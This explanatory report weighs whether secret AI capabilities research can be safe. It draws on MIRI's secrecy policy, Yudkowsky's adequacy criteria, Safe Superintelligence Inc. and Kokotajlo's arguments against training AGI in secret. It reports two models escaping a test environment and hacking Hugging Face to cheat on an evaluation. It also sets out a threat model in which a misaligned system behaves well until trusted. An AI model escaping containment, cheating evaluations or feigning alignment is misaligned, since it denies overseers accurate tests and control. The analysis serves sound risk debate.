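# Whether private AI capabilities research can be conducted safely

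## What private capabilities research is, and what "safely" would mean

In private AI capabilities research, a closed group tries to make AI systems more capable and keeps its findings, methods and systems to itself. The leading AI companies now do much of their work this way, largely for commercial reasons. The question of whether anyone can do it safely comes from people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and who disagree about whether a careful team may advance the technology if it keeps its methods secret.

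### Capabilities and alignment

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. A training method that matches last year's performance with half the chips counts, even if the resulting system does nothing new. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, such as testing whether a system answers honestly and changing its training if it does not.

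Many projects advance both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the main model then learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The method addresses an alignment problem by letting developers convey goals that they cannot write down as a formula. But users prefer smarter models, as Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, so training on their preferences about summaries or computer code can also raise general ability. They call such side effects "capabilities externalities". Work on truthfulness can have the same effect, because a model can become more truthful by being more honest, by being better calibrated about what it does not know, or by knowing more, and the last of these is a gain in capability. Capabilities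 work can also improve safety. Training a model on a large general body of data before its specialised training makes it both more accurate and more robust.

*The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on teaching AI systems from specialised human feedback, describes how its method could both help and harm safety. Better feedback might help AI with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research, but better models of human preference might also strengthen state-of-the-art systems and so hasten the danger. The experiments used small simulated control problems and advanced no practical application, so any capabilities gains would have come later, from other people's work.

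Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring the overlap between safety and capabilities by reporting how much a method improves a safety measure and how much it changes a proxy for general ability, such as image classification accuracy. In their example of detecting anomalous inputs, the safety measure tends to rise with ordinary accuracy, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy. This approach works where a good proxy exists, but nobody may know in advance what a new idea about how large models learn will be good for.

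The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 people with a range of views about this and published the 11 replies as *Anonymous advice*. One respondent thought the distinction was so fuzzy in practice that it should often not guide action. Another thought the label "capabilities" was little guide to whether a project is good or bad, and looked instead at whether it addressed the bottlenecks to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. The main example is making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world. This seems the more useful way to draw the line, because it sorts projects by what they are likely to speed up rather than by what the researchers intended.

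### What a team can keep private

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes openness as "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions". A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, distinguishes more coarsely between technical information, such as papers, data and code, and strategic information, such as goals and timelines, and suggests deciding about each separately. Five things matter for the question in this report.

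A team can withhold its *findings*, the ideas and measurements that would let somebody else repeat the work. Findings are hard to keep secret because people remember them when they leave, and Bostrom counts the movement of staff and interns among the ways ideas spread.

A developer can keep its *code and model weights* private. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Some developers release their weights publicly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that these "open-weight" models catch up with closed systems within a few months.

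A team can keep the *existence of a result* private. Announcing that something works may help a rival even without explaining how, because the rival then knows it is possible. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well the company's models predict the next fragment of text in a fixed sample of its own code. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as prediction improves. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. The post didn't explain how to reach these values, but outsiders still drew conclusions from them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed how little the figure changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and inferred that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did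 after the initial training. The inference may be wrong in detail, since a change in how the models divide text into fragments could distort the comparison. The disclosure is still an example of a publication signal, meaning anything that outsiders can infer from what a team publishes, announces, shows or stops publishing.

The *existence of the project* can also be secret. Rivals then cannot react to the project, and outsiders cannot check it. Larger projects are harder to keep secret. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) notes that companies have stopped reporting their largest models' parameter counts, but outsiders can still estimate the computing power used to train them.

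Finally, a developer may give *access to the finished system* to everyone, to a few chosen customers, or only to its own staff. External deployment makes a system available outside the organisation that built it, while internal deployment is use within that organisation, including for further AI research.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is private on some of these and open on others. It told Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, that it remained committed to publishing all its safety research but held back its capabilities findings. Its stated reason for holding them back was competition. In April 2026 the public knew that its model Claude Mythos Preview existed, but according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), only a small group of organisations could use it, to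 help them prepare defences against the security flaws it could uncover. That November a mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had produced with the help of a research version of Claude that was not public. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities around the proof-checking software Lean said they had formally verified the proof. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is keeping its research secret for profit or for safety.

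### What would count as safe

"Safely" here means with no net harm compared with the world in which the team did not do the work. Even if the team's own prototype is harmless, the work is unsafe by this definition if the idea behind it reaches a reckless competitor. A project that adds some risk can still be safe if it removes at least as much risk elsewhere.

Other people are also working on AI in the comparison world, so AI advances there too. If a rival would have found the same method a month later, the team is responsible for only a month of acceleration. One respondent to 80,000 Hours applied this reasoning to individuals. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one extra researcher adds one part in 6,000. The respondent said the argument does not extend to large laboratories. A private team with a real chance of reaching the frontier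 (the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not) is closer to a large laboratory than to a lone author.

The standard is also modest, since a project might do no net harm and still be a poor use of careful people's time. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a stricter comparison, between racing ahead and putting the same resources into safety research.

As a rough sum, where each term is an expected amount:

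net harm = (others learn + rivals speed up + accident + unchecked power) − (better alignment research + a careful team's lead)

The terms are not independent, since a leak raises the first and reduces the last. No one can observe both worlds, so every value in the sum is a judgement.

The first harm is that *others learn from the work*, through papers, departing staff, theft or hints. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for true information whose spread can cause harm. Here, that is mostly information that speeds up AI development. Even a careful team can't control who uses its ideas once they spread.

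*Rivals can speed up* without learning the method. An impressive demonstration, or even a rumour of one, can persuade other companies to spend more on research and larger training runs. Bostrom explains why a closer race is dangerous. If making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is complete, a developer with a long lead can do that work, but one with competitors close behind may be overtaken by a developer that skips it.

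*The team's own system causes an accident.* This can happen even if the system is never released. OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*. An Anthropic spokesperson says in the same article that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a measure from reliability engineering that helps show what caution would require. A process that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) "nines" of reliability, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If a team has a 99% chance of handling each new system without disaster, and the chances are independent, its chance of avoiding disaster over ten systems falls to about 90%, from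 two nines to one. If the disaster were permanent, the team could not apply what it learned to another attempt.

*A few people gain unchecked power.* This harm can follow even if the system does exactly what its developers want. Bostrom separates the control problem, which is getting AI to do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is getting the people it empowers to use it for the common good. He expects openness, on the whole, to reduce the chance that one developer monopolises the benefits of advanced AI, so secrecy would increase it. But he notes that openness could have the opposite effect if plenty of computing power already exists and only one last idea is missing, because shared knowledge would improve the odds of a small group that happens to have that idea.

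Private capabilities research could also have two benefits. The first is that it could help alignment research, some of which needs capable models. In "debate", for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge evaluate an answer, and future models may do part of the research themselves. The second is lead time, the period before others reach the same capability. A careful team with a comfortable lead could pause, or could run a safer system that is much slower than an unsafe one; Bostrom imagines one a hundred times slower. But a lead also concentrates power, so it can be both a benefit and a risk.

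### How the question arose

For most of the 2010s, the field published nearly everything. Bostrom wrote in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, posted it online before formal review, and sometimes released the code. According to Albergotti, technology companies drew academics away from universities with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Google openly published its paper on the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design.

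The first breaks with the custom of open publishing came from people worried about safety. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most results internal by default. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future.

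Commercial interests then made research secret to a far greater extent than either document had. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Albergotti found, the top firms began asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Google shared little about how its Gemini models worked. Meta was the one large exception at the time, but it later released its flagship Llama 4 without a technical report (Stanford University, 2025).

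Measurements also suggest that AI companies are disclosing less, though the data are noisy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure and found an average of about 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may be an artefact of rewritten indicators and added companies. The earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, was also partly an artefact, because in 2024 companies could submit information they had never made public before. Reversals by individual companies are firmer evidence. AI21 Labs, one of the index's top scorers, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that by 2026, training code, dataset sizes and training duration had also gone undisclosed for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic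 and Google.

OpenAI became somewhat less secretive in November 2026, when it published perplexity figures from its pretraining. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such numbers as closely guarded trade secrets, and OpenAI conceded that they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Two days later Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some of them wanted training to stop altogether, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*.

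People who fear advanced AI disagree about capabilities research. One respondent to 80,000 Hours accepts it if the team works strictly in private, understands the danger and can hold back an unsafe system, but suspects that even such a team reduces the time available for alignment research. Another thinks concerned researchers should work only where the research stays closed and nobody advances the frontier of capabilities. Opponents of secret development reply that secrets leak and that secrecy excludes the people most likely to notice a mistake. Others think one researcher's contribution to capabilities is so small that influence inside a leading laboratory, or the skills learned there, can easily outweigh it.

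## The case for careful research in private

The safety case for private capabilities research starts from the belief that speeding up AI is dangerous. An anonymous respondent whom 80,000 Hours calls Expert 3 expects humanity to kill itself if it gets AGI well before learning how to aim it, because nobody could stop the most wrongly optimistic developers from running their AGIs. On this view, capabilities work mainly brings that disaster closer. Expert 3 thinks this harm far outweighs side benefits such as knowing what the leading laboratories can do or influencing the people who work there.

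### Three conditions

Expert 3 still allows an exception, noting that alignment research sometimes advances capabilities and that many researchers will do capabilities work regardless of advice. Such work can be "prosocial" if the team keeps it strictly private, understands the dangers, and is well able to refrain from deploying an unsafe system. Privacy is meant to stop others from learning from the work, and the other two conditions are meant to prevent an accident. None of the conditions addresses unchecked power, because none limits what the team may do with a system that works as intended.

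The conditions are harder to meet than they sound. Expert 3 says a team must not only try to align its AI but also be able to notice when the system it is about to deploy would not be friendly, which is much more difficult. A team might train a model to be honest, see honest answers in every test, and still be wrong about how the model would behave with more power. Extra teams increase the risk, because the outcome depends on whichever team is most overoptimistic. Suppose ten teams each have an unsafe system and a 5% chance of mistaking it for a safe one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one team makes the mistake is about 40%.

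Expert 3 also distrusts promises of later secrecy. By default, teams that say they will go private when it matters "will happily publish a trail of breadcrumbs" to their insights, perhaps arguing that they could not otherwise hire the best people, and will stop only when it is too late. A team that focuses on alignment and already refuses to publish is only "somewhat better", because even a private team reduces the time available for alignment research. The only clearly good case is a capabilities advance that stays private and follows necessarily from progress on the parts of alignment that extra people cannot speed up. Few researchers can tell which parts those are. The expert's rule of thumb is therefore to avoid advancing capabilities where possible, and otherwise to keep the work private.

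Expert 5 puts the ethics of secrecy more bluntly: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." In game theory, cooperating means doing what is best for everyone if everyone does the same, and defecting means taking a private gain at others' expense. Here, a researcher who publishes a new method gains prestige but shortens the time everyone has before somebody builds a dangerous AGI.

Besides publishing papers, Expert 5's list of ways to defect includes releasing models or source code, drawing attention to the techniques behind a secret advance, showing off capabilities that excite newcomers, and making AI companies look so profitable that other people start one. By this standard, a company that hides its methods but sells a spectacular product is still defecting. Expert 5 does not recommend secret work at the frontier either, and advises people to avoid even colleagues who would be sad about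 not publishing. Expert 5 is arguing for secrecy, and only Expert 3 concludes from that argument that some capabilities research is permissible.

Expert 6 takes a milder view and thinks that publicly disclosed work on the bottlenecks to AGI is probably harmful on balance, though not obviously. Limiting disclosure can often reduce the harm, "perhaps entirely", but the protection can be brittle, and it can also reduce the benefit to alignment research. One possible benefit of capabilities work is more time with systems that are almost AGI, because companies that spend more on training large models now have less room for a sudden jump in spending when AGI is near. Expert 6 expects that extra time to draw attention to alignment, make experiments easier and let institutions adapt. Institutions can't adapt to models they don't know about, though a secret team could still do the experiments.

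### Why MIRI closed its research

MIRI's 2018 policy is the most detailed defence of secrecy by an organisation that was not trying to make its AI more capable. Nate Soares, who signed the announcement on behalf of several MIRI staff, described the research goal as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. One line of research looked for new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent by design, as an alternative to gradient descent, which sets a model's weights through repeated small adjustments. MIRI did not expect to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency. Even so, under the new policy it would release most results only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

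The argument starts from the possibility that an alignment insight is also a capabilities insight. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. The first is interval arithmetic, in which a program works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it returns bounds of about 1.97 and 2.03. The user learns how large the error could be, but the calculation is no faster, so discovering interval arithmetic carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which modern AI depends. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, it should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

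Probability and statistics, by contrast, were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though probability theory does not by itself let a computer recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. If a theory of alignable AI were like probability theory, publishing it could open new routes to more capable systems, and the benefit of publishing would be much less clear.

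MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would find. The consequences of a basic idea may take years to appear, so Soares argued for caution and possibly very long delays. He noted that this argument is weaker if AGI is near. If deep learning, the approach behind today's models, was already close to AGI in 2018, a new theory would have little time to affect capabilities and would mainly be useful for making deep learning systems safer. Progress since then has come mostly from deep learning, the case in which MIRI had the least reason for secrecy. Given what he knew, Soares was reasonable not to want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

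Secrecy was also meant to help the researchers think. According to Soares, many of them flinched away from ideas whose effects on capabilities they had not yet worked through. Almost any deep idea about alignment was suspect if they had to consider what might follow five or ten years later, and looking only for ideas that were fine to share would exclude much of what they needed to explore. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared without a long process. There they could wait to judge an idea's danger until after they had it, and researchers reported that they thought more freely and that their brainstorming went further. The evidence is the researchers' own impressions, with no comparison of what they produced in open and closed rooms, and MIRI's leaders later judged that their research efforts had failed.

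Withholding a finding is also easier to reverse than publishing it. A group can publish a secret result next year, or share it with a few trusted groups, but it can't take back a published one. This favours secrecy when the danger is uncertain and more will be known later. Soares acknowledged that waiting has drawbacks. Other people have less time to build on a result that comes out late, and they may waste effort rediscovering it.

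MIRI could do this partly because few outsiders used its work. One of its best-known results, logical induction, is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Soares said that machine-learning researchers had no practical use for it. He compared such results to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later distilled into a few lines. Most scientists could wait for Maxwell's version. But if a laboratory found a cheaper way to train large models, rivals could use it immediately, so the laboratory would have more reason than MIRI had to keep it secret, and rivals would have more reason to look for it.

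Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get scientific feedback. He considered these drawbacks substantial but still expected MIRI's research to go faster overall.

A later post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, applies similar reasoning to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The author guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that closing it now would slow its growth. But the author argues that if the field succeeds well enough to matter for safety, it will probably find serious capabilities improvements first, and will need to go private before then. The post suggests a network of people in different organisations who share their results and commit not to use them to advance frontier capabilities. It adds that people who want more secrecy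 should start with the capabilities research that others do openly.

One reader objected in the comments that interpretability is more like a set of software tools than a single great discovery. Thousands of users improve such tools by complaining, fixing small errors and adding features, and a closed group would lose that help. The reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everybody could then look inside their models. Another reader thought that the worried researchers would be the ones to slow down or go quiet, leaving the fastest progress to teams that like to share and believe capability solves alignment by itself. This second objection damages the case for secrecy more, because it applies even if the careful researchers never leak anything. They would also have to stay ahead of the other teams.

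### What an adequate project would need

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, by MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets out what such a team would need. Yudkowsky wrote the list in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like, and MIRI published it years later. It has six requirements, each with several grades from "token" upwards, and the grade that counts is "adequate".

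*Trustworthy command* concerns whoever controls the project and its results, legally and in practice. At the adequate level, everyone in charge, including every board member, fully understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board would not object if the technical leaders were prepared to erase the disks in case the board suddenly tried to release the AI to the public.

*Research closure* is the ability to keep findings from getting out by default. Everyone on the project must understand and agree with it, and information must stay within a smaller group whenever the rest don't need it.

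With *strong operational security*, a major government should be unable to steal the code quietly without an unusual effort. All staff undergo screening like that for a government security clearance, and the AGI runs in a guarded room on machines with no connection to outside networks.

*Commitment to the common good* means that, in the short term, the project cares more about not destroying or harming humanity than about doing everything it thinks is a good idea. For the long term, it commits to something like "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

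*Alignment mindset* requires a technical leader who has already shown they can invent deep new alignment measures, and who has almost unlimited influence within the organisation. Everyone there expects alignment to be extremely hard. The project aims for the least capable AGI, doing the least dangerous work, that could prevent the next project from destroying the world. It writes down the assumptions on which safety depends and keeps checking that they are true.

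*Sufficient resources* means enough computing power, talent and unpublished knowledge to stay ahead. In his summary, Yudkowsky calls for a lead of at least a year over less cautious competitors, but for a grade of "adequate" he requires two years over everyone.

The year comes from his view that the last stage would unavoidably take at least that long. In this stage, a team would have an AGI but could not yet trust it to carry out even the smallest task that would stop others from destroying the world. Throughout it, anyone with the code, including a thief, could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and cause the catastrophe. A competitor less than a year behind would reach the same point before the careful team had finished.

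Stolen ideas could be nearly as bad as stolen code. Yudkowsky guessed that someone with the key ideas from a project on its way to an alignable AGI could build an unalignable one with a tenth of the labour. The lead therefore depends on secrecy and security, and hiring more people to move faster also increases the number who could leak the ideas. The argument assumes that one AGI without safeguards is enough to destroy the world, and that the first careful team can use its own AGI to stop everyone else. A one-year lead would matter less if several powerful systems could keep one another in check. Otherwise, the first team would have a veto over what anyone else did with AGI, which is why Yudkowsky cared so much about who was in command.

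In a September 2021 chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky argued that a project could not leave secrecy until the end. If a team closes its research only in the last months before AGI, almost everything a rival needs will already be public, and the rival will take perhaps three months longer. Keeping ideas inside the company is not enough either, he thought, because if 150 people know them, some will chat over a beer with outsiders present, and others will copy the work once a crisis is visible. The alignment start-up Conjecture later based a secrecy policy on the same idea, that people should know only what they need to know.

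The chat also covers researchers' incentive to disclose their work, which rules alone can't fix. Researchers gain status and pay as they move from a quiet internal result to a public demonstration, then a paper, the code, and the model itself. Yudkowsky wanted laboratories to promote people for discoveries they never published, because few would accept secrecy if it ended their careers.

### Whether any project qualifies

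MIRI wrote in 2017 that it knew of no project that met all the conditions, though it saw ways one might. Yudkowsky considered DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the obvious candidate in terms of resources, but thought it fell short on other conditions and needed to be more closed. He thought OpenAI was further behind. By 2021 he was saying that nobody seemed able to run sizeable closed machine-learning projects full of trustworthy people. He would have settled for working with five particular people at Anthropic, separated from the rest of the company.

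The leading companies have since become much more secretive, but their public models show no sign of a year's lead. Zvi reported in *AI #195*, in November 2026, that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's recent Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and trailed it by three points on a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis. These comparisons cover only released models. A company could be further ahead with something unreleased, but it couldn't be sure of its lead without knowing what its rivals were hiding. OpenAI also published its perplexity figures that month, which fits poorly with Yudkowsky's standard of closure, under which staff keep information even from colleagues who don't need it.

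The other requirements are harder to judge from outside, and alignment mindset may be impossible to judge that way. Yudkowsky admitted that people who lack it may be unable to recognise it in others, or to tell useful paranoia from empty statements about safety. He offered no written test, and said that in practice a new project would have to trust either him or Soares, though he did not rule out a project led by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A funder who doubts Yudkowsky's and Soares's judgement has no way to apply the criterion, so the list is more useful for ruling projects out than for finding one to support.

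### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is the closest real example of the kind of team Expert 3 has in mind. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that SSI's website promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and says the company will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. SSI originally planned to release no products before building it, which would spare the company the commercial pressure to ship something every few months and give rivals little to study.

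SSI took secrecy seriously. It had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning the company on their LinkedIn profiles, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks wireless signals, before entering the office. Two years after its launch, SSI had published no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), though it had raised more than $7 billion.

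Sutskever has since moved away from a single release at the end. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and well in advance, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. If he is right, a team that shows nothing until it has finished gives everyone else no chance to prepare, and misses what it could have learned from weaker systems in ordinary use.

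In July 2026 SSI announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, which invested in the company and agreed to supply systems that would increase its computing power by "an order of magnitude" (NVIDIA, 2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips. Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI had research worth scaling up. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia invested after gaining rare access to that secret research and spoke of significant milestones. Outsiders therefore learned that SSI's research had persuaded a well-informed investor, but not what SSI had found.

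More hints followed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another of SSI's backers, then wrote that he had access to what would be the year's most important model. He did not name its developer, but 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) recounts that people linked his post to Baker's remark and to an unverified rumour. The rumour was that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described a model that could update its weights while reading a document. The rumours may be wrong, and Baker's forecast is unconfirmed. If they are right, investors' excitement gave rivals a research direction to try before SSI had published anything.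 A model that keeps changing its weights would also be harder to clear for release, because it would change after the company had tested it.

SSI comes closest to Yudkowsky's standard on closure. A tenfold increase in computing power makes it a more serious competitor but does not show that it leads anyone, let alone by two years. Its command structure is also uncertain. Gross, who had been chief executive, left for Meta in 2025, and Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, which is the kind of pressure SSI was set up to avoid. Two years without a release do not show that SSI can hold back an unsafe system, because outsiders do not know whether it had a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

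## The case against building powerful AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, made the case against secret development in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). He thinks a secret project would probably end with a dangerous system that its developers trust, and that even a safe system would give a tiny group enormous power. His concern is what insiders would do if outsiders knew nothing about their work, whereas defenders of private research worry mostly about how outsiders would use the findings.

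### From a secret project to a catastrophe

Kokotajlo starts from the belief that there is a good chance of AGI before the end of the decade. He defines AGI as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

Companies already know about new capabilities before the public does. Kokotajlo guesses, without offering data, that a company typically announces a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. The public may not be able to use the capability until long after the announcement, as with Claude Mythos Preview.

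He then predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will try to keep it secret for longer than this, even while they use the system to build more powerful ones. They would fear that the public would turn against them, rivals would race harder, and the government would shut them down. Secrecy would also become easier, because AI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know about it. He admits he could be wrong if an AGI has to learn from millions of customers, since its developer could then hardly hide it. The debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic about keeping future models for internal use fits his prediction. But so many people told Axios about the debate that either company would probably struggle to hide something much bigger.

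Secrecy would limit who could check the system. Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for finding out whether it is aligned. A similarly tiny group of company leaders and a few executive branch officials would read their reports and decide what to do. Suppose the safety staff proposed retraining the system so that people could monitor its high-level thoughts. Retraining would take time and money, the new system would be less powerful, and nobody could be sure the method worked. The leaders might decide the existing system was probably fine, and no outsider would know they had faced the choice.

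Kokotajlo includes the White House because he thinks even selfish company leaders would want its support. If they hid the project from the President, a whistleblower could alarm the White House, which might shut the project down. A President who already knew about the project and had agreed that it must be kept from China would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result under these conditions is a broadly superhuman system that is misaligned but that the decision-makers believe is aligned. He argues that developers can find and fix alignment failures that a system does not try to hide, but a model with a goal its developers would remove has a reason to behave well until they trust it. Once the model has wide permissions, a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic, and he expects at least a few in a hurried and largely automated project. He compares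 this with SpaceX, whose rockets have blown up even though the company can simulate them using well-understood physics. Nobody has similar laws for predicting what goals a neural network will have after training.

He says his probabilities for this are guesses. He gives 15% each to a system with goals its developers did not intend and to one whose goals change in unfamiliar conditions, and 5% each to three other kinds of misalignment, including one in which the system faithfully reflects its creators' vices. These add up to 45%. His remaining figures, for a "Type 0" and a "Type 6" that he does not define, bring the total to only 95%. The numbers show roughly how worried he is, but they are not reliable enough to use in a calculation.

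An open project could also build a misaligned system without noticing. This part of the argument therefore depends on whether outsiders can find problems that insiders would miss.

If the system turns out to be aligned, Kokotajlo worries about the people who control it. They could use it to take over the US government, or abuse their power in smaller ways. For example, they might fear being put on trial for risks they had taken earlier if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid a trial. Krakovna (2016) had already written in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

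### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity because he expected it to cause an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He now thinks this race is largely happening anyway, and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't.

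He had also thought that the best protection against bad people seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects the situation to be chaotic enough to tempt even good people, and he believes there is a real alternative in which power never becomes so concentrated. Even if he is wrong about rivals, and an announcement would speed them up considerably, a secret AGI would still give its owners too much power.

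### Was the Manhattan Project hidden from Congress?

Kokotajlo's main historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He says its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

The historian Alex Wellerstein broadly agrees. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, he notes that Stalin learned of the bomb project from Soviet spies before Harry Truman knew about it. President Roosevelt had not told Truman, even as his vice president. Wellerstein says the spies had no interest in interfering with the project, and its administrators were more afraid that Congress would cut their funding and shut it down.

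But some members of Congress did know. Officials first paid for the project with money Congress had approved for other things, such as the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they wanted more, and they asked congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production", as the reporter Catie Edmondson describes in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Only seven or eight lawmakers knew what the money was for. One senator got a phone call an hour before a secret briefing, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going.

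Other lawmakers came close to finding out. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who investigated waste at military sites, became suspicious because officials kept refusing to let him visit the project's plant at Oak Ridge. Truman, then a senator, also asked about the spending. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, the secretary of war persuaded him to drop his investigation. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary Patterson (1945) called it "a constant problem" to get the money while protecting the secret. He added that officials had described the project in general terms to a House subcommittee, in secret sessions.

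The lawmakers who learned the truth about the Manhattan Project still funded it. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, even claimed that the congressmen who finally visited Oak Ridge asked whether it needed more money, although Edmondson warns that some of Groves's claims should be treated with caution. The administrators may therefore have overestimated the danger of telling Congress, at least in wartime. But secrecy did prevent public argument about the bomb. "There was no oversight. There was no debate," Wellerstein says in WQXR's *Manhattan Project*.

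The analogy to the Manhattan Project is weaker as evidence that rivals will always find out. The United States began the project for fear of a German bomb and kept it secret from Germany, whose physicists seem to have been surprised by the news of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union did find out, because it had spies inside the project.

Kokotajlo also recalls that some of the project's physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life on Earth. They did the calculations, argued for a while and decided the test was safe. They were right, so a small secret group can sometimes judge an extreme risk correctly. But they could base their calculations on well-tested physics, and Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to face similar arguments with fewer calculations and more speculation.

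### A middle course

Kokotajlo now wants something between releasing a model's weights and telling nobody that the model exists. The public would know what the latest systems could do, and could watch and criticise the people making the decisions. Scientists could study the models and examine the arguments that the models are safe. The weights would stay secret so that terrorists couldn't get them.

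He would begin by getting chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, even if they could. Reporting rules, some voluntary and some imposed by governments, would then make secret training impossible without breaking a commitment. Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed benchmarks, it would publish its best internal results. It would let at least 10,000 outside researchers query every model it was still using internally, under heavy monitoring, to look for misalignment and do alignment research. It would also publish a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Employees could criticise the safety case on social media without asking the company first.

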